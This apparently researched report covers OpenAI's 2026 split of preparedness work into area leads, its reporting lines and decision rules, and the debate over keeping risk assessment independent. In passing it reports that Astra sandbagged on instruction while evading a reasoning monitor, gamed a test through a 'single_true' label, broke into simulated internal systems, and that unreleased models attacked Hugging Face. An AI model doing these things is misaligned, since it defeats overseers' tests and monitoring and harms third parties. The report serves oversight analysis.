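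Astra passed three of the four High tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Two of those three tests may now be too easy to be useful, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Astra passed none of the Critical tests, but their thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of the four Critical thresholds, and wrote that choosing a threshold was difficult.

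These tests also need close supervision by people who know the field. OpenAI retired an older Critical test in which the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some earlier versions of Astra had inferred that only one does, because a label in the test software contained "single_true".

All four Critical tests concern design, so they provide little evidence of whether a model could make a threat unaided. OpenAI has also started to examine this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which an outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself, using harmless organisms. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, describes the new model's results on the established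 tests as a slight fall at the High level and slight progress at the Critical level. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not sure.

Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results to rate the whole biological and chemical category. It still builds safeguards against both.

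Those safeguards use the same layers as the cybersecurity ones, with a separate access programme for vetted life-science organisations. OpenAI expects a would-be attacker to need tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single harmful answer getting past the safeguards than about someone being able to get help repeatedly.

An outside test in the autumn showed how testing and safeguards connect in this area. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the fix, the model refused every such request. Versions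 with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in an inner layer that would not have been customers' only protection. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Somebody at OpenAI had to turn that finding into a change in the model within days, and a single leader for biology could speed up that kind of work. OpenAI has not named that leader.

### AI self-improvement

A model reaches High in this area when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. An early sign would be an AI agent better than any human research scientist. A later sign would be an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace the company could keep up for several months.

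The thresholds describe effects on a whole research organisation, but most of the tests measure a model's performance on one task. In the most realistic test, OpenAI tried GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High. Other tests covered training a small language model, improving an existing model, writing fast code for AI chips, and competition problems in machine learning. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra could design and run training at the largest scale.

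OpenAI concluded on 3 September that Astra was below High. Three days later it published figures on how much its researchers already used AI. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour. Kahn called this more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured effort, and an agent can spend a day on an approach that fails.

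Other figures make the September rating easier to defend, although three agent-workdays per researcher seems well beyond the High threshold of one good assistant each. Use was very uneven, with the median researcher spending a little over $600 a day on computing for agents and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under direction, and an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer.

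So the leader for this area needs both a test score and an estimate of how much the company's agents speed up its research to settle the rating. The estimate requires data on spending, failed experiments and human corrections that only the research organisation has. The rating can change quickly. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High, the first model it had released to the public at that level. Mowshowitz praised the company for "admitting this rather than dodging".

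The framework also requires OpenAI to protect against misuse before releasing a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls, because the fear is that progress inside the company will outrun its ability to supervise its models. OpenAI went beyond this requirement for GPT-6.2 Astra by adding monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz considered these "not nothing" but doubted they would be enough when they mattered most.

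Scandinaro moved to this area, reportedly to focus on its implications, but no source says that Scandinaro leads it. An area lead would have to oversee the tests, defend the rating and make sure the safeguards existed. Someone studying the implications might instead work out how people could supervise research done mostly by AI, without being responsible for any particular model's rating.

The Financial Times report gives a small hint in favour of the larger role. The newspaper named biology and cyber as the areas going to existing teams, which leaves self-improvement as the one the former head of preparedness could have kept. But O'Brien and TNW presented those two areas as examples, so self-improvement may also have gone to an existing team. OpenAI has not named the leader for self-improvement either.

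### Work that belongs to no single area

Work on sandbagging crosses areas most clearly, because a model that hides its abilities can spoil the tests in all three. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring system then checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate mistakes. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

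OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it tends to. Even so, a finding that Astra is below Critical in biology depends partly on the model having tried its best. OpenAI reported the sandbagging results alongside its research on monitoring, outside the system card's preparedness chapter, so a different group may have done the work.

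Strong cyber capability can also weaken the defences against other risks. OpenAI wrote in the framework that a model able to get around the company's sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. That probably explains why cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating already requires safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use. GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of 22 test targets modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into one. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind that software, but anyone responsible for the safety of automated AI research would need to know the result.

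Biology and AI research overlap too. In one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, agents had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual biological refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures AI research skill but also bears on biological risk, so it could reasonably belong to either leader.

Some tasks are common to every area. OpenAI uses one design of misuse monitor for both biology and cybersecurity, and its system for catching misaligned behaviour covers all of its most capable models. In August, OpenAI estimated that the internal version of that system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm a false alarm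 within 30 minutes.

Keeping the ratings consistent may be the hardest shared task, since the areas use different kinds of evidence. In biology, several thresholds come from the scores of human experts. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also relied on demonstrations against real software. How OpenAI handles uncertainty matters as much as the scores. It rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, and it tightened controls because it could not rule out a Critical rating, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI had asked in September whether it could rule out a High rating in self-improvement, the 3.1 figure would have made it harder to answer with a plain yes.

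OpenAI has said little about who does any of this work.

| Work | What OpenAI has said about who does it |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the framework's research categories | The SAG receives the results; nothing on who produces them |
| Tests for sandbagging and hidden reasoning | Nothing on which team runs them |
| Nuclear and radiological risk | It will consult the US government, because much of the information is classified; no internal owner named |
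| Responding to serious monitoring alerts | The safety, security and research teams |
| Forecasting future capabilities | The Preparedness team's job in 2023; nothing since the July change |
| Keeping standards consistent across areas | The SAG approves threat models and reviews test results; nothing on who prepares the comparison |

### Whether anyone "holds the whole picture"

Jain and the SAG both see all three risk areas together. OpenAI said on 18 August that all the area leaders report to Jain, and the SAG reviews the results for every category. TNW's claim a day earlier that no single team now "holds the whole picture" is therefore wrong if it means that nobody sees all three areas together. In September and again in November, OpenAI also published its ratings for all three areas in one document.

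TNW also overstated the Preparedness team's former authority. It wrote that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", meaning the judgement that a model had reached a critical threshold. Under version 2 of the framework, the SAG was already responsible for that judgement, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. The Preparedness team could influence the judgement through its tests and advice.

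The claim is more convincing if it is narrowed to say that Jain receives three reports but may not have staff who look for a biological risk in an AI research test, or who notice that two areas treat uncertainty differently. Jain is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems. OpenAI hired the head of preparedness to coordinate threat models, tests and safeguards full time, and it has not announced a replacement. If Jain has people who do that work, perhaps under the Preparedness name, a team still tracks risks across all the areas. If not, the job falls to Jain and to a committee that depends on what the separate areas send it.

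## Who the area leads report to and who decides

The area leads report to Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Chen reports to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These managers hire staff, set priorities and allocate resources. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision whether a model is too dangerous to train or release follows a different route, through a committee, the chief executive and the board.

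The evidence for the reporting line is weaker towards the top. OpenAI said that the area leads report to Jain. The evidence that Jain reports to Glaese is a memo that Chen sent to staff in July. Only a commentator's newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, states outright that Glaese reports to Chen, although Chen's announcement of Glaese's new job strongly suggests it. The link from Chen to Altman is inferred from their titles.

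### How safety came to sit under research

OpenAI set up this reporting line in two steps, in March and July 2026. The account of the March step is second-hand. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a commentary based on reporting by the technology news site The Information, Altman told staff that he would stop directly overseeing the safety and security teams. Safety went to Chen, and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman would focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres.

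A year earlier, The Verge's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as Sam Altman pivots to technical focus* reported that Altman would focus on research and products while Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, ran daily operations. Chen became chief research officer in the same reshuffle.

No OpenAI announcement of the March move has come to light. But the July message to staff about reorganising the safety teams came from Chen, which makes sense if Chen was already in charge of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also described the July merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, but did not identify the first.

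The July move is better documented, because Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, had seen Chen's memo. Glaese was already vice-president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Under the memo, Glaese also took charge of the safety teams, and Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI before, became interim head of Safety Systems. Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen confirmed that Glaese now led both research and safety.

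In the same week, Johannes Heidecke, whom Jain replaced, told colleagues about leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. The Next Web listed preparedness evaluations among Heidecke's responsibilities. According to the reports, Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but none establishes that the reorganisation was the reason.

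Most other coverage of the merger relayed Wired's story, including ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), a Bloomberg item. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* added that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness at that point. So the merger did not itself remove the post, and the July change was a separate, later step. According to the newsletter, Heidecke was due to leave at the end of July, and the Financial Times dated the July change to the same time. The people who tested models for catastrophic risks therefore lost their immediate head and the head of the wider safety organisation at about the same time.

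The merger also put more managers between preparedness work and Altman. The head of preparedness worked within Safety Systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), and so presumably reported to Heidecke. If the account of the March move is right, Heidecke reported to Chen, which left two managers between the head of preparedness and Altman. An area lead now has three: Jain, Glaese and Chen.

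### Whether Jain's post became permanent

In July OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke, according to The Next Web. In August its spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have given Jain the job without announcing it, or the spokesperson may have just left the word out. "Head of safety" could also be shorthand for "head of Safety Systems", or it could mean a wider job.

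There was no known announcement of a permanent appointment or of another candidate by early December 2026, so Jain's status remains unconfirmed. That status could matter in a dispute, because an interim head who wants a costly delay may have to ask the same people who are choosing the permanent head.

No report has described a change since August in the line from Jain up to Altman. The structure below Glaese was less settled. In mid-August Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. By early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned, but his exit did not change who reports to whom. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle, quoted his essay in The Atlantic, in which he argued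 that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error".

### The separate line for decisions

Under the framework, staff submit their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which sends a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership". OpenAI defines that term as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

That person makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains. They also appoint the SAG's members and chair, and must provide the resources for preparedness work. The SAG cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, because the framework allows the leadership to decide without it and states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Deciding without the SAG can help OpenAI stop something quickly, but the chief executive could also use this power to go ahead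 with a model before the SAG has finished its review.

The main check on the chief executive inside the company is the written record. OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. Some staff could therefore find out if Altman overruled the SAG, though the public might not, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a release but not the SAG's advice.

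OpenAI has not disclosed whether Altman has designated anyone to make these decisions. If he chose Chen, Chen would run the research, manage the safety staff and decide whether the research could continue. If Altman kept the role, someone above the research organisation would still make the final decision, though he has reportedly given up direct oversight of safety. The account of the March move covers who manages the teams but not who has the power to decide.

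Public appearances also do not establish who decides. When OpenAI explained its new safety measures to reporters on 18 August, Axios quoted Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who is not in the reporting line from Jain to Altman.

Version 2 of the framework assigns no duties to the head of preparedness. The 2023 version set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the SAG, but version 2 names only "the safety organization leader" as overseeing the policy with the SAG. Before the merger, that description fitted Heidecke. It could now mean Jain, who heads Safety Systems, or Glaese, who is in charge of all the safety teams.

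OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document covering its legal obligations, formally allows the head of preparedness to propose changes to it. This power is small, because the head of Safety Systems, the SAG, the general counsel and several other executives have it too. But the document lists the head of preparedness and the head of Safety Systems as separate posts, which shows that OpenAI still treated the head of preparedness as a distinct senior role two months before the July change. For decisions about releasing models, the document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework.

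### What the board can overrule

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports and information, but the Preparedness Framework gives the full board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the leadership to wait for the committee before acting, so a review could come after OpenAI has released a model or resumed training it.

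OpenAI wrote these rules in April 2025, when it was clearer which board "the Board" meant. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and each has its own board. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation said in 2026 that the committee's remit covers safety and security across all of OpenAI. The Foundation's board presumably now holds the power to reverse decisions, but the framework still has its old wording. Another board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the risks covered by EU law.

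OpenAI also made commitments about the SSC to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the restructuring. Under these commitments, the committee can itself require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that some of the commitments could be "a really big deal if the board members take them seriously", but could also prove to be only words on paper. He was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, the committee would have to judge OpenAI's decisions mostly from material management had prepared.

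### Who sits on the two committees

OpenAI has publicly named members of the SSC. Zico Kolter has chaired it since September 2024. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He also joined the Foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

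Christiano is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. To limit the conflict of interest, he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI in that job. The restriction does not appear to apply to his work on the SSC, which mainly deals with such matters.

The SSC used to be much closer to management. Obsolete reported that when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and several senior employees, among them Pachocki and Aleksander Mądry, then head of preparedness. By September Altman was no longer a member. Now the area leads' findings pass through the SAG and the chief executive before the SSC reviews the result, unless the committee asks for them directly.

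Much less is public about the SAG. OpenAI has named only one chair, Sandhini Agarwal, who took over around February 2025 and left the company in July 2026. SAG members serve renewable one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, so Agarwal may have stopped chairing the group before leaving. No successor is publicly known, and OpenAI has not published a list of members.

Without the members' names, it is hard to judge how independent the SAG is. OpenAI's framework describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, which could include people from legal, security or policy. The shorter summary of the framework calls the members "internal safety leaders". If most of them run safety teams, most now report to Glaese, and some may be reviewing work that they or their own managers supervised. Members from across the company would be less involved in that work, but perhaps have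 less technical knowledge.

The framework allows the SAG to seek independent expert opinions, which could help with either problem. OpenAI also announced plans for another advisory body, a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced outside cybersecurity defenders, as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg.

### A hypothetical finding, step by step

Suppose OpenAI is partway through training a new model that it has no plans to release yet. Testers run cybersecurity tests on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. It scores above the indicative threshold for Critical and appears to have broken into a well-defended system without help. The framework can still apply, because OpenAI has committed to testing a suitable checkpoint when its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development.

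The table shows what happens to the finding under each of the two arrangements. OpenAI has not published its procedure for the first steps, so the entries for those steps are inferences from the job advertisement for the head of preparedness and from the August statement.

| Step | Single head of preparedness | Area leads | Who is publicly named now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers report the result | To the head of preparedness | To the cybersecurity lead | Nobody |
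| A manager judges how serious it is | The head of preparedness, who also sees the other areas | The cybersecurity lead, then Jain, who sees all three areas | Jain |
| Staff send a Capabilities Report to the SAG | The head of preparedness oversees the report | The cybersecurity lead probably oversees it | Nobody |
| The SAG decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more tests | Same | Same | Nobody |
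| The leadership decides what to do | Same | Same | Altman, as chief executive; no designated person |
| Staff stop the work and build safeguards | The head of preparedness coordinates the safeguards | The cybersecurity lead, Jain or Glaese could coordinate them | Chen for research; Brockman, reportedly, for security |
| The SSC reviews the decision and the board can reverse it | Same | Same | Kolter as chair of the SSC; Bret Taylor as chair of both boards |

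The formal decisions are the same under both arrangements because the framework never gave the head of preparedness a role in them. The July change matters most in the first days, before the SAG has a report to review.

During those days, somebody has to decide whether the result is real or partly due to missing protections or a flaw the model remembered, as in some of Astra's tests. A cybersecurity lead is likely to spot such problems faster than a head of preparedness who also covers biology and AI research. That is an advantage of the new arrangement if the lead has enough authority to interrupt other people's work.

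The head of preparedness was better placed to follow up on what the finding meant for the other areas, and could have told the staff responsible for self-improvement to check whether the model could also evade their monitoring. A cybersecurity lead would have to persuade a colleague of equal rank or ask Jain to step in.

The framework's rule on halting development applies to Critical models, so training might continue while the SAG and the leadership decide whether this model is Critical. The framework gives nobody below the chief executive explicit power to stop a training run during that time. It does allow an urgent review, in which the SAG's chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. That makes the chair one of the most important people in an emergency, but the current chair's identity is not public.

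This gap also existed when OpenAI had a single head of preparedness. OpenAI narrowed it in August 2026 by requiring the safety, security and research teams to pause work after certain serious monitoring alerts. Those alerts concern a model's actions, such as trying to cross a security boundary, so a high score in an authorised test would not necessarily trigger one.

If the leadership orders a halt, people in several parts of the company have to carry it out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. For an unfinished model, the research safeguards matter most, and they depend heavily on research and security staff who do not work for the cybersecurity lead. If security still reports to Brockman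 and safety to Chen, Altman is the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both. The head of preparedness would have faced the same split after March, but had the job of coordinating safeguards across the two groups.

Jain and the cybersecurity lead might also disagree, for example if Jain thinks the result came from a faulty test and the lead thinks it is genuine. Before a release, the results must go to the SAG either way, because the framework requires a Capabilities Report for every covered model. The timing is less strict during training. The SAG can choose when to order a deeper investigation of a model that may be near Critical, but it first needs to know about the result. An area lead who thought managers were holding back a finding could use the company's procedure for raising concerns, as any employee can.

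OpenAI's public statements do not show how these steps work in practice. In August, OpenAI wrote that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, but it did not say who had reached that conclusion.

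## Whether risk assessment should sit inside research or apart from it

OpenAI made two separate changes in 2026, though most commentary treats them as one. It merged safety into research, which changed whom the people who assess catastrophic risks report to, and it gave each risk area its own leader, which divided the job among more people. A company can make either change without the other. A bank, for example, can put a risk officer on every trading desk and have them all report to a chief risk officer who doesn't run a desk, which divides the work but keeps it independent. OpenAI had the reverse arrangement for a few weeks in July, when its head of preparedness covered all three risk areas but worked under a research executive.

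Much of the criticism of the July change is therefore about the merger. If working under research leaders makes it harder to delay a model, the head of preparedness already had that problem, and putting the three areas back under one person would not solve it.

### The case for working inside research

In a statement about the merger reported by Zeff, Mark Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument starts with the pace of releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that major models were already appearing about every 110 days in 2024, and Chen told staff in July that OpenAI's release cycles had become much shorter. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can delay the launch or add a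 filter, but it is too late to change how researchers trained the model.

Some harm also happens before launch. Models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, so a final check before release would have come too late. Afterward, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Researchers and engineers have to build those protections into their systems. Safety staff who work alongside them are more likely to hear about a risky training run before it starts.

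Dividing the work by subject adds expertise, because a biologist is more likely than a generalist to know whether a model's laboratory advice would work. TNW, setting out the case for the change, also pointed out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. It said many security organisations had moved analysis closer to engineering for this reason, but gave no examples.

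Chen's reasoning supports the merger better than it supports the division by area. The July memo described coordination problems, and three leaders need more coordination than one. The main argument for area leads is their expertise, but OpenAI has said little in public to support it beyond calling them "strong research leaders".

### The case for keeping it apart

Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, as The Next Web reported in July. They can argue this without suspecting anyone of bad faith, because research leaders are there to produce better models and managers normally have a say in their staff's pay, promotion and computing budget. Many preparedness judgements, such as whether a target was hardened or whether the remaining risk is low enough, are also close enough that a small bias could change the outcome.

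In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford described how this could happen. The people who build a model often test it during training, and because they want to release it quickly, they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Pausing development would also be extremely costly for the company, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett noted that a separate team might run the final tests before release. Critics fear that a merger will weaken that separation.

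The Preparedness Framework puts some pressure in the same direction. OpenAI tells the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That is reasonable, but it means the company's main source of safety advice must also consider how much its recommendations would disrupt development. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* objected to Chen's memo on similar grounds, arguing that Chen named speed as the source of the problem and then treated it as fixed.

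Safety staff also need to be able to disagree with their managers without losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns. Nothing known about the case ties it to the merger, but it shows why critics want safety staff to be able to take concerns to someone other than their managers.

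Dividing the work among area leads raises a different problem, because someone still has to combine their findings. Suppose a model falls just short of the danger threshold in both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each lead could accurately report that the model is below the threshold, but a model that can nearly defeat OpenAI's monitoring and nearly do the company's research unaided may be more dangerous than either report suggests.

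Dividing the work can also leave nobody to hold responsible. TNW argued that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to a named team after a bad decision, whereas OpenAI has not named its area leads. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett advised against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives because doing so can dilute it. But his advice is about senior executives, and all of OpenAI's area leads still answer to one person, Saachi Jain.

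Jan Leike made his complaint about "shiny products" when he resigned in May 2024, though some of the August coverage made it look new. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered it in Fortune on 17 May 2024, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

When Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities in May 2024, the company still had a Preparedness team. He had also been co-leading Superalignment, another dedicated safety team, to which OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power. If his criticism was fair, having separate teams was not enough to protect their work.

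### How each side answers the other

OpenAI can point to its two-week training pause in August as evidence that a company with safety under research can still stop work, at least in some circumstances. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause alongside new security measures that followed the Hugging Face attack. A research chief who takes a warning seriously can also act on it directly, whereas a separate team would have to persuade that same person or appeal to someone higher up.

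Critics can reply that the pause was an easy case, because OpenAI's models had just attacked another company. It shows that OpenAI's leaders will stop when they themselves are alarmed, but not what would happen if an area lead was alarmed and the research leaders were not.

Critics also have a good answer to Chen's point about timing, since safety staff can join planning meetings and read experimental results from the first day without reporting to research managers. Supporters of integration would say this underrates informal contact. Separate risk staff may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them, which is one of the standard criticisms Schuett lists.

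That is a real drawback of separation, but a company can reduce it by giving safety staff a right to the data. A lack of independence is harder to make up for, because access doesn't help an employee whose manager disagrees and has the last word. Chen's argument therefore shows that safety staff need to be involved early, but not that they need to report to the head of research.

### The three lines of defence

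Banks and many other companies combine closeness with independence through a standard model called the "three lines of defence". The people who build and sell the product are the first line, and they manage its risks day to day. Risk, legal and compliance specialists form the second line, and they help the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and reports directly to the board.

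Schuett applied the model to AI companies. At a research laboratory, the first line would be the senior researchers who run individual projects, led by the executive responsible for research or product development. The table shows where OpenAI's bodies would fit.

| Part of the model | Its job | Closest match at OpenAI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Build the product and manage its risks | Research and product teams; area leads when they design safeguards | Close |
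| Second line | Advise, monitor and challenge the builders | The SAG; legal and compliance reviews; area leads when they test models | Partial, because the area leads report up through research |
| Third line | Check the other two independently and report to the board | No internal audit role in the Preparedness Framework | None |
| Governing body | Oversee management | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the board | Close on paper |

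The area leads are the hardest to place. OpenAI calls them research leaders, and they work under the chief research officer, which suggests they belong to the first line. But assessing whether a colleague's model is dangerous means challenging the people who built it, which is the second line's job. The old head of preparedness also had duties in both lines, since the job covered both tests and safeguards.

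The SAG looks more like a proper second line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gave OpenAI 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, the highest score of any company. It gave OpenAI only 50% for having a body that can challenge management, noting that the leadership can decide without the SAG, but this was still the joint highest score among the twelve developers.

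Stelling and colleagues also gave the SSC 90% as a board-level risk committee. They gave OpenAI zero for a central risk function that coordinates all risk management, although the Preparedness team existed at the time. They scored only what each company had committed to in writing. The framework did not commit OpenAI to keeping such a team, so the July change removed no written commitment.

OpenAI also scored zero for internal audit. This is a serious gap because directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Without an auditor, the SSC might read that a model is below Critical in biology and have no independent way to check whether the tests were any good.

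In its May 2026 governance document, OpenAI promised continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk staff follow the rules. These reviews would catch a missing report more easily than a weak biological test. OpenAI did not say that the reviewers answer to the board.

An internal auditor would not have to slow down every release. Gomez and colleagues compared audits of models, of the technical systems around them and of company governance. They judged that governance audits go out of date most slowly and disrupt releases least, and that model audits do worst on both counts. For instance, an auditor could check whether every worrying result from an area lead had reached the SAG, and how long that took, without repeating any tests.

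Internal auditors are also limited by their technical knowledge, can be won over by senior managers, and remain employees of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that argues for outside auditors, notes that companies sometimes describe internal audit as independent when it has only some operational independence from product teams. Outsiders have conflicts of interest too, since many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that develop it. The paper therefore recommends public registers of interests and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

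In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full model reduces risk. The closest evidence was a survey about internal audit alone, covering 37 multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the audits may have reassured them without reducing risk.

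### Evidence from banks and NASA

Better evidence on independence comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied about 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was, based on factors such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the directors on its risk committee were.

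During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, smaller losses on the worst days for their shares, and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

The study did not randomly assign risk officers to banks, so part of the result may reflect the banks' own caution. A cautious bank will probably both lend more carefully and pay its risk officer well. The index also combines independence with seniority, pay and the quality of the board's committee, so it cannot show which of them matters most. Banks can also check a risk officer's judgement against long records of loans and losses, whereas OpenAI is trying to prevent events that have never happened.

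The index rates risk management as stronger when the risk officer ranks close to the chief executive. This is the study's most relevant part for OpenAI, which moved the other way in 2026, with more managers between preparedness staff and Sam Altman. The study is much less useful for judging the area leads, because it did not compare banks that divide risk work by subject with banks that keep it in one team.

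The loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia is a more detailed example of how a lack of independence can cause harm. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam strike. The programme responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget was also responsible for its technical requirements, including decisions to waive them. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers began treating it as a maintenance problem. Worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme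 should have had to prove that it was safe.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and approve every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

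Under the board's recommendation, reviewers could be independent without being remote or poorly informed. The board wanted the authority to rest with engineers who had deep technical knowledge but no stake in the schedule. A similar arrangement at OpenAI would let the biology lead work beside researchers every day, while someone outside research funded the lead's team and approved any decision to relax a threshold.

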